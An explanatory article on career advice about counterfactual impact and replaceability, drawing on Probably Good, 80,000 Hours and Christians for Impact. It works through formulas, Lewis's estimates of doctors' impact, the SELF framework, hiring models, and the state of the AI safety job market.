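# Probably Good on counterfactual impact and replaceability in career choice

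## What Probably Good tells people to ask about a job

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person does something and what would happen if they didn't. Career advisers use the idea to correct the natural tendency to judge a job by adding up the good that the worker visibly does. If a nurse had turned down her post, for example, the hospital would probably have hired another nurse, and most of her patients would have been treated anyway. The idea is common in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good, and Probably Good explains it as one of its "core concepts" for people choosing a career.

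Probably Good is a nonprofit that helps people find careers that do good. The brothers Omer and Sella Nevo announced it in November 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Probably Good* entry. At launch it presented itself as a more generalist counterpart to 80,000 Hours, an older careers nonprofit that concentrates on a list of priority problems. Its advisers start from a person's own values and circumstances, and they will help someone who has settled on global health or climate change. In 2024 Probably Good added that it gives more weight to moral uncertainty than 80,000 Hours does and tends to refer people who already put the far future first to 80,000 Hours. The founders have since moved to the board and chosen a new executive director. *We grew ~10x last year* (Probably Good, 2026) reports more than 500 advising calls and more than 85 people helped into impactful careers over roughly a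 year and a half. Probably Good's job board held over 1,600 roles by the end of May (Probably Good, 2026, *Probably Good's Quick takes*).

### The basic concepts

Direct impact, also called tangible impact, is the good or harm a person visibly does in a job. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses the second term and describes a job applicant who considers both direct and counterfactual impact. The applicant would never try to run a tobacco company, because of the direct harm. For other jobs, the applicant also considers that the next-best candidate would usually do the work if the applicant didn't, probably with similar skills and values.

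Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would produce the same value in a job if a person turned it down. The simplest estimate of the person's counterfactual impact is D − R, where D is the value they would produce in the job and R is the value their replacement would produce. If the replacement would do equally well, D − R is zero and the person is fully replaceable. If the employer would find nobody else, R is zero and all of the person's direct impact is counterfactual. Most jobs fall somewhere in between.

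That sum covers only what happens in the job itself. Taking the job also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same time or money. For someone with two job offers, the opportunity cost of the first is whatever they would have achieved by taking the second. Someone who works out D − R for each offer and picks the larger has already accounted for opportunity cost by comparing them, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

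Marginal impact is the value added by one more worker or one more dollar. Suppose a charity with 50 staff helps 10,000 people a year. The average is 200 people per worker, but a fifty-first worker might not help another 200, since the charity may already have done the easy work or may be short of medicine rather than staff. *A framework for comparing global problems* applies the same idea to whole fields, ranking problems by how much an additional person could add. Marginal impact is often confused with replaceability, which is about whether one person's decision changes the size of the workforce at all.

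### Four examples

Probably Good explains the idea on its page *Counterfactual Impact* (2023). Christians for Impact, a group that advises Christians on their careers, published an adaptation that draws heavily on that page. The adaptation, also titled *Counterfactual Impact* (2024), takes the reader through four cases.

The first example is a volunteer at a soup kitchen that serves dozens of people. Twenty others applied for the position, and the kitchen chose arbitrarily. In one sense, the volunteer helped feed dozens of people. But without the volunteer, the kitchen would have taken another applicant and probably fed just as many, so the volunteer's counterfactual impact may be zero.

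The volunteer's counterfactual impact is exactly zero only if several conditions hold. The most important is that the kitchen chooses arbitrarily, which makes any applicant as good as any other. If it had interviewed everyone and picked the best cook, the volunteer's impact would be the gap between that cook and the next best, which is likely to be small but more than zero. The other applicants also have to stay available. A volunteer who drops out in the third week, after the other twenty have made plans, may leave shifts unfilled. The example also ignores what people would otherwise do with their evenings. If the applicant who lost the place tutors children instead, the volunteer has indirectly produced some tutoring by taking the place.

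In the second case, Gregory Lewis, himself a doctor, estimated that an average doctor saves about 90 lives over a career on a direct count but closer to 25 counterfactually, because in a hospital with one doctor fewer, the others would take over the most important cases. This is an estimate of marginal impact, since the post stays empty and the remaining doctors rearrange their work. It stays well above zero because some of the missing doctor's work goes undone. If another student would have taken a particular doctor's place at medical school, the figure for that doctor would presumably fall further. This is not advice to leave medicine. Probably Good's *Careers in medicine*, a profile published with the group High Impact Medicine, is meant partly for doctors who are strongly inclined to stay in clinical work.

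Christians for Impact's third case is about opportunity cost. A charity raises a million dollars and spends it on medication that saves 10 lives. But its fundraising pitch is so good that donors give it money they would otherwise have given to an extremely effective charity, which could have saved hundreds of lives with the same sum. The campaign therefore does harm overall, even though it saves lives directly.

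The example assumes that all of the money would otherwise have gone to the better charity. That is an extreme assumption, but the conclusion holds under a much weaker one. If "hundreds" means 200 lives, the better charity is twenty times as effective per dollar. The campaign then achieves nothing on balance if only 5 per cent of its million would have gone there, since 5 per cent of 200 lives is the 10 that the campaign saves. This is true even if the donors would have spent the other 95 per cent on holidays. If more than 5 per cent would have gone to the better charity, fewer lives are saved with the campaign than without it.

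80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* argues that £1,000 brought in by one fundraiser would most likely have reached another charity eventually, because total giving is a roughly constant share of GDP each year. 80,000 Hours concludes that the fundraiser does good only if their charity is more cost-effective than the one that lost the money, and that people who raise funds for worse-than-average charities probably do harm. The evidence seems thin for so strong a conclusion. The national total can hold steady while many individual appeals bring in new money, because each appeal is far too small to show up in it. Still, the argument gives a reason to doubt that all the money is new, and that doubt is enough to worry about when some charities are twenty times as cost-effective as others.

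In the last case, by contrast, a donor offers to match every dollar that others give, so someone who gives $100 causes $200 to be donated, and their counterfactual impact is twice their direct gift. Christians for Impact adds that this depends on what the matcher would otherwise have done with the money and whether other people would have taken up the match.

Both conditions can undo the doubling. If the matcher had already decided to give the full amount to the same charity, the $100 gift adds only $100. If there was a 50 per cent chance of that, the expected total is $150. A match with a ceiling that other donors would have reached anyway adds nothing. If the matcher would have given the money to a better charity, the gift could do less good than an unmatched $100 donation. So counterfactual reasoning can raise an estimate as well as lower it, but a donor has to know something about the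 matcher's plans before counting the matched money.

### How far to trust an estimate

Christians for Impact cautions that people usually can't estimate the full counterfactual impact of their decisions reliably, especially for speculative matters such as a future career path. It advises considering counterfactuals where they are clear and significant, which can at least help people avoid common mistakes. The soup kitchen meets that standard because twenty interchangeable people are waiting. So does the bad charity, because a twentyfold gap leaves room for large errors about where the money would have gone. A choice between two decent jobs, each with a few other plausible candidates, often won't meet it.

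Counterfactual impact is hard to estimate partly because a career has no control group. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Scared Straight, a US government programme for children. Crime rates fell among the children who took part but fell faster among those who didn't, so the programme appeared to reduce crime while actually increasing it. Nobody can make that comparison for a job offer, because a person either takes the job or doesn't, and can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

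Probably Good has the same problem when it measures its own work. A reader asked in May 2026 how it separates the career changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway. Probably Good replied that it asks people how likely they were to make the change without its services, reads the notes they share and looks at which services they used. It called this very much a work in progress. These methods are sensible, but the first relies on people guessing what they would otherwise have done and telling the organisation that helped them, so their answers may well overstate its influence. The methods also address only whether Probably Good caused the move, not whether those 85 or so people achieve more in their new jobs than the next candidates would have.

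A rough version of the idea can still guide a decision without any estimate. In a July 2026 comment on Hasselblad's *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (2026), a post about another job board, Probably Good explained why its own board covers so many roles. It highlights about 20 per cent of them, those whose impact it is more confident in. It expects that many people should also look outside that group, for reasons that include counterfactual impact and personal fit, but it did not explain the reasoning. Presumably the best-known roles attract the most strong applicants, so a good candidate may make more difference in a role that fewer such people apply for.

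### Replaceability and the SELF framework

For judging a particular role, Probably Good has a framework with the acronym SELF. In July 2022 Probably Good named its four factors as problem significance, method efficacy, role leverage and personal fit, and said it was "by no means reinventing the wheel". The factors are, in plain words, how much the problem matters, how well the approach works, how much this role lets one person do about it, and how well the person's strengths and interests suit the job. SELF multiplies them:

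Impact = problem significance × method efficacy × role leverage × personal fit

Because the factors are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and a factor near zero keeps the result low however good the others are. A gifted researcher working on a treatment that doesn't work has very little impact. 80,000 Hours' *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?* presents a closely related framework, in which the ways to have more impact are a more pressing problem, a better intervention, more leverage and better personal fit.

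Replaceability is not one of the four, though it can enter indirectly. Someone who judges a problem's significance partly by how few people work on it is making a marginal judgment, which takes into account the other workers in the field but not the other applicants for this job. Method efficacy concerns the approach, and is the same whoever carries it out. A job with more leverage may even make the person who takes it easier to replace, since a large budget and a say over policy are likely to attract able applicants.

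Of the SELF factors, personal fit comes closest to measuring replaceability, but on the ordinary reading it measures only how well someone would do the job. To measure replaceability, it would have to measure how much better they would do the job than their replacement, and the two readings can rank jobs differently. Suppose the first three factors multiply to 100 for one job and 40 for another, and the candidate's fit is 0.9 in both. Their SELF scores are 90 and 36, so the first job ranks higher. If the next candidate's fit would be 0.85 in the first job and 0.4 in the second, the replacements would score 85 and 16. The first candidate would then add 5 in the first job and 20 in the second, so the second job ranks higher. This ignores what the two replacements would do instead, which could narrow the gap or reverse it again. Probably Good also has a separate core-concept page on comparative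 advantage, which is about who should do which work.

Other frameworks include replaceability explicitly. *The Three Axes of Success* (Chen, 2026) scores a career on wealth, autonomy and meaning, and defines meaning as counterfactual social impact scaled by the importance of the problem and by personal replaceability. An explicit term is harder to forget, but it can lead to double counting. A figure for counterfactual impact already excludes what the replacement would have contributed, so a user who then lowers it for replaceability counts the replacement twice. With SELF, it is simpler to score the job once for oneself and once for the likely replacement, then compare the scores.

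## Estimating the difference one person makes in a role

An applicant can estimate the difference they would make in three steps. They value the work they would do in the role, subtract what their replacement would have done in it, and then subtract the net value of their own next best option. As a formula:

D = V − R − A

In this formula, D is the overall difference that choosing the job makes, and V is the value of the applicant's work in the job, which was D in the simpler formula D − R. R is still the value of the replacement's work, and A is what the applicant would add by taking their next best option. This formula is a teaching device and doesn't come from Probably Good.

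Suppose V is 100, R is 80 and A is 50, in whatever units the applicant cares about. Then D = 100 − 80 − 50 = −30. D can be negative even when the work itself does good. This applicant would do the job well, and better than the replacement by 20, but they would add 50 elsewhere, so taking the job leaves things 30 worse overall.

A has to be a net figure. If the applicant would produce 90 in the other job and someone else would have produced 40 there, A is 50. Because the formula already includes A, any D above zero favours the job. This simple version assumes that the employer always fills the post, and it ignores what the replacement would do instead.

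V − R is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in R changes it a lot. If R is 90, the applicant adds only 10 in the role, and if it is 70, they add 30. Neither error changes the decision here, because the job is the better choice only if R is below 50. Working out how wrong R would have to be to change the decision is often easier than estimating R.

### Why V has to be marginal

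Suppose the employer in this example has five staff when the post is full. It produces 1,000 units of value with the applicant, 980 with the replacement and 900 with the post empty. V is 1,000 − 900 = 100, and R is 980 − 900 = 80. The average per worker with the applicant is 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200. An applicant who used that average for V would get 200 − 80 − 50 = 70 and take the wrong job.

Christians for Impact's *Marginal Impact* (2024), an adaptation of Probably Good's *Marginal impact* (2022), uses Wikipedia to show how large the gap can be. More than a billion people use Wikipedia every month, and maintaining its technical infrastructure costs around $36 million a year, or about a third of a cent per reader per month. A new donation would be very cost-effective if it paid for that infrastructure. But Wikipedia has raised well over $100 million annually in recent years, so the servers are already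 paid for and the donation goes to whatever comes last in the budget. Christians for Impact cites a former executive director's view that most of the extra money goes to efforts with high costs and unclear results.

The $36 million figure is undated. Audited accounts from the Wikimedia Foundation (2024), the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, show revenue of $185.4 million in the year to June 2024, with $3.1 million spent on internet hosting and $106.8 million on salaries and benefits. Hosting alone surely understates the cost of running the site, since some of those salaries pay engineers who keep it working. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported record revenue for the following year, and an opinion piece in The Signpost (2026) put the annual total at $208 million. The figures in the example are therefore old, but its point holds, because even if running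 the site costs $36 million, the 2024 revenue was about five times that.

The same reasoning applies to an engineer considering a job at the foundation. V is the difference one more engineer would make to the foundation's work, which has little to do with the engineer's share of the benefit to a billion readers. Christians for Impact points out that marginal value can also exceed the average when an organisation has large fixed costs. If a charity has rented a clinic and bought the equipment but has no doctor, the first doctor's marginal value is nearly the full value of the clinic's work.

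### Lewis's study of doctors

In *How many lives does a doctor save?*, Lewis (2015) tried to measure the average and marginal value of a UK doctor. 80,000 Hours first published the study as a series in 2012.

To estimate the average doctor's impact, Lewis started with work by John Bunker, who listed treatments for the most common diseases, took their benefits from clinical trials and added them up across the population. Bunker credited medicine with 5 to 5.5 years of the rise in life expectancy since 1900, minus 0.5 to 1 year for the illness that medicine causes, plus five years free of disability. Lewis converted this into seven quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of healthy life) per person, with 4.5 from longer life and 2.5 from less disability. He multiplied by the UK's 62.6 million people and divided by its roughly 172,000 doctors. That gave each doctor 2,552 QALYs, or about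 90 lives per career. Lewis called this an upper bound, partly because treatments do better in trials than in ordinary practice and partly because nurses, scientists and others deserve some of the credit.

He then estimated what one more doctor would add, using three comparisons between countries:

- He fitted a curve to World Bank figures on life expectancy and doctors per head. The curve rises steeply up to about one doctor per 1,000 people and then flattens. At the UK's level of 2.7, one more doctor raises national life expectancy by about five minutes, which works out at 950 QALYs over a career.
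- A regression on figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also took account of income and health spending. It gave about 670 QALYs.
- World Health Organization data on years lost to death and disability gave about 645.

The average of the three estimates is about 760 QALYs, or 25 lives. Lewis put the 95 per cent confidence interval at 600 to 920 QALYs, which looks far too narrow, since the effect of extra doctors in the OECD regression wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Lewis also set aside a cruder method that gave only 120 QALYs, or about four lives. It converted a doctor's salary into QALYs at the rate the National Health Service (NHS) will pay for them, and he thought it wrong to assume that the NHS moves money freely between salaries and treatments.

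The number falls from 90 lives to 25 because the remaining doctors take over the most urgent cases, not because a new hire fills the post. If a hospital recruits a replacement instead, it has as many doctors as before, and the loss depends on how much worse the new one is. *Replaceability* (jefftk, 2012) describes a surgeon who retires early, at 47. Her colleagues work longer hours while the hospital looks for a new surgeon, who then takes over. In the formula, the colleagues' cover reduces V, and the new surgeon's work is R. Including that cover in R as well would subtract it twice.

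So the 25 lives are an estimate of V. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote the study's section on replacement. He reasoned that if more people are willing to be doctors, pay falls slightly and the NHS can afford to employ a few more of them. Ten new doctors would then lead to six extra posts and displace four people. If those four came from the weakest tenth of doctors, with about 55 per cent of average output, the ten newcomers would add the equivalent of roughly eight doctors. That lowers the estimate to about 600 QALYs, or 20 lives.

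The figure of six extra posts appears to be a mistake. Todd assumed a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.75 for doctors. The standard formula divides the demand elasticity by the sum of the two, which gives four posts in ten. Correcting this gives about 510 QALYs, or 17 lives. Neither the original estimate nor the corrected one deserves much weight, because the UK regulates doctors' pay and caps medical school places, as Todd acknowledged.

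Lewis's July 2023 revision gave much lower estimates. It measures a doctor's impact by the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost, that the doctor averts. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)* puts the average at 2,100 DALYs per career, or 70 lives at 30 DALYs each. *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* estimates the marginal impact using a new curve across countries. Adding one doctor to the UK's 300 per 100,000 people cuts the yearly burden from 26,678 DALYs to 26,673. Over 40 years, those five DALYs a year add up to 200, or about seven lives. When Lewis controlled for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the effect halved to about three lives and was not statistically significant.

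He made two more corrections by judgement. He thought other health workers deserve at least half the credit, and that the figure should be at least halved again because medical school places are fixed and another applicant would take the place. His final guess was one or two lives per career, although halving the figure twice gives slightly less than one.

| Lives saved per UK medical career | 2012 study | 2023 revision |
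|---|---|---|
| Average share per doctor | 90 | 70 |
| One more doctor, with colleagues adjusting | 25 | 7 |
| The same, controlling for wealth and other factors | 22 (the OECD regression, one of the three behind the 25) | 3 |
| After allowing for replacement | 20 | 1 or 2 (also shares credit with other health workers) |

In October 2024, more than a year after the revision, Christians for Impact was still using the figures of 90 and 25 to illustrate replaceability. The later numbers are the better choice for someone choosing a career today, but only as a rough guide. The data cover about 200 countries, and those with more doctors also tend to have more money, better schools and cleaner water. Leaving out one of these factors attributes its effect to doctors, but including them all leaves too little data to separate their effects. Lewis also had no data on what replacements achieve, so that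 step relies on economic theory in the first version and a guess in the second. The study covers the typical doctor treating patients in the UK, so it can't give V for a particular post in an understaffed emergency department or for medical research.

The study does support the large drop from average to marginal value, which appears in both versions. The marginal value also varies greatly by country. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* estimates that one more doctor averts 2.5 DALYs a year in the UK, 62 in Kenya and 141 in Burundi.

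Lewis's figures also show how easily A can outweigh clinical work in a rich country. He equates the UK figure, over a 40-year career, with a gift of about $17,000, or $425 a year, to a charity recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by cost-effectiveness. A career that let someone give that much more than they would have given as a doctor would match the good done in the clinic. Only the extra giving belongs in A, since doctors can donate too.

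### Finding evidence for R

An applicant can't look up R, but the employer knows something about it. The best time to ask is after an offer, when the answer can no longer put the job at risk. A good first question is "What would you do if I said no?" Calling the runner-up that afternoon suggests a high R, while advertising again or sharing the work among existing staff suggests a lower one.

The applicant can then ask the employer how close the next candidate was. Employers have a reason to flatter someone they want to hire, so it helps to ask for facts, such as how many finalists they would have been happy to hire. Even an honest answer probably exaggerates the gap between the top two candidates, because interviews are an imprecise measure of how well people will work, and whoever came first was probably a little lucky on the day.

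How long the post has been open is also useful to know, especially if other people have turned it down. A year-long search suggests a shortage of suitable people, but it could also mean that the pay is poor or the employer is slow. If the organisation has managed well during that year, V may be low as well as R.

People can find some evidence of how replaceable they would be in a role before applying. Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends medical staff to conflicts and disasters, often demands extensive experience, doesn't always recruit in every specialty and is always keen for donations. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that the organization may need other things more than willing doctors, so an additional doctor could be fairly replaceable. This inference is reasonable for applicants in general, but a surgeon with a rare skill might still be very hard to replace.

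### Measuring the effect of career advice

Probably Good has to make a similar estimate about itself, and it relies partly on people's own guesses at how likely they were to change career without its help. Its count of more than 85 career changes includes no discount for people who would have moved anyway. The size of that discount can change the estimate a lot. To use two invented percentages, if 85 people had an average 40 per cent chance of moving anyway, Probably Good caused about 51 of the moves, but if the chance was 70 per cent, it caused about 26.

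There is direct evidence that people answer such questions badly. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared participants' own judgements of three US employment programmes with the effects estimated from randomised trials. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes and a modest one in the third, which they attributed to better wording of the question. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, looked closely at one of the programmes, which provided job training. Participants' answers were related to how much help they had received, how well they were doing afterwards and how much had changed since they started, but not to the programme's estimated effect on them.

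This is a particular problem for Probably Good, because all 85 people have changed career. If they judge as the trainees did, they will tend to credit the advice because a big change followed it. Gratitude may strengthen this tendency. Probably Good does ask them directly what would have happened otherwise, which may help. It could learn more by asking people, before they get any advice, how likely they are to change career. If it has more suitable applicants than its advisers can see, it could choose among them at random and, a year later, compare those who were advised with those who weren't.

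Even a perfect answer would have to be combined with D for the new job. If someone had a 40 per cent chance of making a move anyway, Probably Good's expected effect through that move is 60 per cent of D. In the worked case, D for the job is −30, so the expected effect is −18 and the advice would have done harm.

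## When "someone else would do it" misleads

The applicant in the worked case should take their other option, according to the sum 100 − 80 − 50 = −30. But the sum is based on the assumptions that the employer would certainly hire a replacement and that the replacement would do nothing of value if the applicant took the job. Both assumptions are often wrong, and correcting them can reverse the decision.

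### Posts that stay empty

Suppose there is only a 0.7 chance that the employer would fill the post if the applicant declined. The expected value of the replacement's work is then 0.7 × 80 = 56, so D = 100 − 56 − 50 = −6. The job is still the slightly worse choice, but it would be the better one if the chance were below 0.625.

The 0.7 can also reflect a delay in hiring a replacement. If the applicant would stay for 30 months and the employer would need nine extra months to find someone else, the replacement would cover only 70 per cent of that time. 80,000 Hours' *Working at effective nonprofits* makes this point about specialised roles that take a long time to fill, when the applicant already has the skills and could start immediately. It also describes "threshold hiring", in which a funder will pay for anyone who meets a certain standard, so an extra applicant who meets it adds to the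 staff without displacing anyone.

Some jobs have hardly any other candidates. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of someone who already had government security clearance when Covid-19 arrived, and who was hard to replace because normal hiring is too slow for a crisis. Dangerous or unpopular work, such as fighting Ebola in West Africa, is another case. The essay sensibly warns readers to find out why nobody else wants a job before taking it.

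A long list of applicants doesn't prove that the employer would fill the post. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discusses a recruitment round at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés. Open Philanthropy gave trials to 12 people and hired five, although Todd thought it clearly had the money for more. He took this as a sign that it was short of people who could do the research with little training, but said he didn't know why it hadn't hired more.

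In some jobs, the chance that someone else would fill the post is also close to 1. Todd's example was British barristers, because he understood the profession to limit their numbers. Since the pay is good and places are capped, someone is always waiting for one. An employer that does leave a post empty keeps the salary, so the loss is smaller than it seems if the employer is short of money and has another good use for it.

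Christians for Impact's adaptation of Probably Good's counterfactual page doesn't discuss empty posts as a correction to "someone else would do it", though its doctor example relies on a hospital having one doctor fewer. Christians for Impact comes closer in *Comparative Advantage* (2024), which also draws heavily on a Probably Good page. There it points out that even an average worker could have a large counterfactual impact when a profession is short of people. So Probably Good's guidance seems to include the idea, but not as a step in judging a particular offer.

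### What the replacement does instead

If the applicant takes the job, the runner-up is free to do something else. 80,000 Hours calls this the "spillover" benefit and gives the example of a charity that campaigns against factory farming. The person who misses out on a job there will probably find another way to help animals.

Suppose the runner-up's other work is worth 40. It counts only in the 70 per cent of cases where they would otherwise have taken this job, so it adds 0.7 × 40 = 28. D rises from −6 to 22, and the job is now clearly the better choice.

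That figure is too high if someone else might have done the runner-up's other job. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance of that, and that their work would have been worth 30. The expected loss is 15, which leaves 25 of the 40. The addition is then 0.7 × 25 = 17.5, and D = 11.5. The corrected formula for this case is D = −6 + 0.7F, where F is the net value of the freed work.

When one person takes a post, the person who would have filled it goes elsewhere, which can set off a series of job changes called a displacement chain. In the essay's example, a software developer joins charity A. The runner-up goes to charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled. The less skilled developer goes to charity C and replaces someone who wasn't fully qualified. All three charities end up with a better developer, even if the gap between the first two candidates was small.

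A chain has value only if the runner-up shares the applicant's aims and has other useful work to go to. Todd said that the benefit disappears when the job would otherwise have gone to someone who doesn't care about impact. Arden Koehler, who interviewed him, pointed out that if a field has only a hundred good roles and the applicant takes the last one, the runner-up has nowhere useful to go. Todd answered that the runner-up could still earn to give, which sets a lower limit on F. But he accepted that if donating does much less good than the job, the applicant becomes more replaceable again. F can be negative if the runner-up's fallback is harmful work.

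One objection is that nobody can trace a chain like this. Applicants rarely know who came second, let alone who would have taken that person's next job, and they could justify almost any choice by changing their guesses about these strangers' careers.

But a decision often requires knowing much less than the whole chain. In the worked case, D is positive whenever F is above about 9. F is probably above that if the runner-up would go to a similar charity, but probably not if they would return to an unrelated office job. Later links also count for less, because each happens only if all the earlier ones do. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career* suggests asking hiring managers what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job, which would give direct evidence about F.

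This answers the objection when F is clearly large or clearly close to zero, but it doesn't help much with two similar jobs. The essay covers all of these effects and still ends without a way to compare two policy jobs.

It is also easy to correct only one side of the comparison. A was 90 − 40 = 50, assuming someone else would certainly have filled the other job. If that job also had a 0.7 chance of being filled, and the person displaced from it would also do other work worth 25, A would be 90 − 28 + 17.5 = 79.5. The first job is worth 100 − 56 + 17.5 = 61.5 before subtracting A, so D would fall to −18. The positive results hold only if 50 is already the corrected figure. That could be true if the other option is a well-paid job that would otherwise go to someone who would donate nothing.

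Christians for Impact's adaptation of the counterfactual page doesn't mention chains. In the worked case, leaving them out gives a D of −6 instead of 11.5. The omission matters most for Probably Good readers who apply for jobs alongside other people trying to do good.

### How much candidates differ

R depends on how good the runner-up is. If R is 50 instead of 80, the expected value of the replacement's work is 35, and D = 100 − 35 − 50 + 17.5 = 32.5, which is 21 more than the previous figure.

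An R of 50 means the applicant would achieve twice as much as the replacement. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that such a gap "wouldn't be crazy", even in rounds with hundreds of applicants. He was giving his impression from hiring at organisations he knew. Whether it holds elsewhere depends on how much ability varies among applicants.

Robert Wiblin built a simple model of this for 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019). He drew imaginary applicants at random and compared the best two. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between them shrank as more people applied and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If the average worker produces 100 units and the standard deviation is 20, the gap is only 6 units, so losing the first choice is a modest setback.

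Wiblin then tried a log-normal distribution, in which most people are fairly close together but a few are far better, as with incomes. The gap between the top two applicants now grew as more people applied. A larger pool had more good runners-up but was also more likely to include someone exceptional, and the second effect was stronger. On this model, the person who wins a very competitive job can be hard to replace.

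As the number of applicants rises, the absolute gap between the winner and the runner-up grows only because the winner's own output rises so much. The proportional gap still shrinks. If the underlying normal curve has a standard deviation of 1, the typical runner-up is about 58 per cent as productive as the winner among 10 applicants, 70 per cent among 100 and 75 per cent among 1,000. So if V is 100, R would typically be about 70 in a round with 100 applicants, which is lower than the 80 in the worked case but well above 50.

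Wiblin was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. He cited some evidence that doctors' output is close to normally distributed, and suspected that academic research has much larger differences at the top. He also noted that people who would be terrible at a job rarely apply, while the most talented are often looking for something more senior, which would both make the finalists more similar. The difficulty of judging candidates also narrows the differences. When Wiblin added random errors to the employer's assessments in a further test, the gaps between the people it ranked highest became smaller.

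The number of posts matters too. One organisation told 80,000 Hours that it found its best applicants hard to tell apart, but it was hiring ten people at once. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Someone who takes the last of ten identical posts should therefore assume that R is close to V.

Personal fit in Probably Good's SELF framework does not account for the next candidate. Christians for Impact's adaptation of the comparative advantage page defines comparative advantage by how a person's skills and strengths compare with those of others who could do the job. A reader would have to combine the two pages to get from R = 80 to R = 50.

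### Comparative advantage

The best person for a job may still do more good elsewhere. Comparative advantage identifies the work in which a person gives up least, compared with the others available to do it. 80,000 Hours explains it with two people, Carlie and Dave, who can each work in research or outreach:

| Units of impact | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

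If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, they should both work there and produce 11 units. Comparative advantage matters when there is only one useful post of each kind. They then produce 8 units if Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, but 6 if they swap. So Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better at research than he is.

The formula gives the same answer once it includes the replacement's other work. If Carlie does outreach, her work is worth 7 and Dave's research is worth 1. If they swap, her research is worth 2 and his outreach is worth 4. Her D for outreach is therefore 7 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 2, and Dave's is 4 − 7 − 1 + 2 = −2.

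The result depends on each responding to the other's choice. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should do research, because a second outreach worker adds nothing. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks comparative advantage matters when a group coordinates closely to fill a limited number of posts. It advises people to start with the job in which they would achieve most on their own, then adjust if they have good evidence about the others.

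Small groups can sometimes get that evidence. In 80,000 Hours' early days, Todd and a man called Matt each considered either running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt could earn more, so Todd took the job. An applicant who sees only a job advert can't make this comparison because they don't know the other candidates.

Probably Good does include comparative advantage as a correction. In Christians for Impact's version, a great researcher would be only an average manager, but their colleagues are just as good at research and would be awful managers, so the researcher should probably take the management job. For people who can't compare themselves with colleagues, Christians for Impact suggests looking for professions with a shortage, or for rare skills and rare combinations of skills. These are reasonable substitutes,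 although a rare skill is useful only if somebody needs it.

### Todd's advice and the people who didn't apply

Todd corrected 80,000 Hours' earlier claims about replaceability in 2015. In the 2020 interview, he defined a replaceability factor as a person's counterfactual impact divided by their visible impact. If a doctor seems to save 100 lives but 90 of those people would have been saved anyway, the factor is 10 per cent. Koehler pointed out that the name is confusing, because the factor is lower for people who are easier to replace.

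He listed four things that affect it:

- Diminishing returns, as in Lewis's study of doctors.
- Supply and demand, which he had also applied to doctors in that study. He guessed that this would leave about half of the impact on average.
- Differences in performance that pay doesn't reflect, such as those between surgeons on the same salary.
- Spillovers, where the replacement does something else.

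V already allows for diminishing returns, so deducting them again would count them twice. In the worked example, the other corrections raise Todd's factor from 20 per cent to 61.5 per cent.

Todd concluded that people should mostly ignore replaceability. It might halve someone's impact, he said, but career decisions usually involve much larger uncertainties. He advised looking at personal fit, the organisation and the problem it works on. This is good advice for someone choosing between options that may differ tenfold. It is less convincing when the options are close, as in the worked case, where these corrections alone change which job is better. However, the estimates are also least reliable in close cases.

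Crude versions of the idea have put people off applying for jobs. One contributor to the EA Forum reported hearing about once a week from someone who wouldn't apply to an organisation because more suitable people probably would. A commenter there said that for years such thoughts had stopped them from applying for any job in effective altruism. A coach who works with leaders in the movement described clients who worried that someone else in the world might do their job better, some of them long after they had taken the job.

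These are anecdotes and can't show how common the problem is. But the reasoning is mistaken even if the person is right about the competition. If someone better applies, the employer can hire them, and the weaker applicant has lost only the time it took to apply. Replaceability matters only once the applicant has an offer. And if every good candidate stays away because they expect the others to apply, the employer can't hire any of them.

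Too much encouragement also has downsides. Other forum posts describe highly qualified people who applied for at least five jobs in effective altruism and got none. Todd's advice was to apply for ambitious jobs but keep a less competitive backup.

### Hiring in AI safety

AI safety, which tries to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, is a common example of a talent-constrained field. Recent evidence suggests it has a shortage of senior people and a surplus of junior ones.

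MATS Research, part of a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that organisations don't have enough senior researchers to supervise junior staff, so they hire very selectively and promising newcomers can't get in. It also found that AI automation is raising the standard people have to meet.

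*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026. The older *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* estimates that most technology companies working on AI safety probably get more than 100 applications per position.

A low acceptance rate is weaker evidence of replaceability than it looks, because the same people apply to many programmes. Todd put the normal rate for job applications at 1 to 10 per cent, and said that a field short of skilled people might still accept only 6 per cent. The first correction also depends on how often employers leave posts empty, which the number of applications doesn't show. The number of graduates is more informative, because it suggests that plenty of trained people are competing for junior posts.

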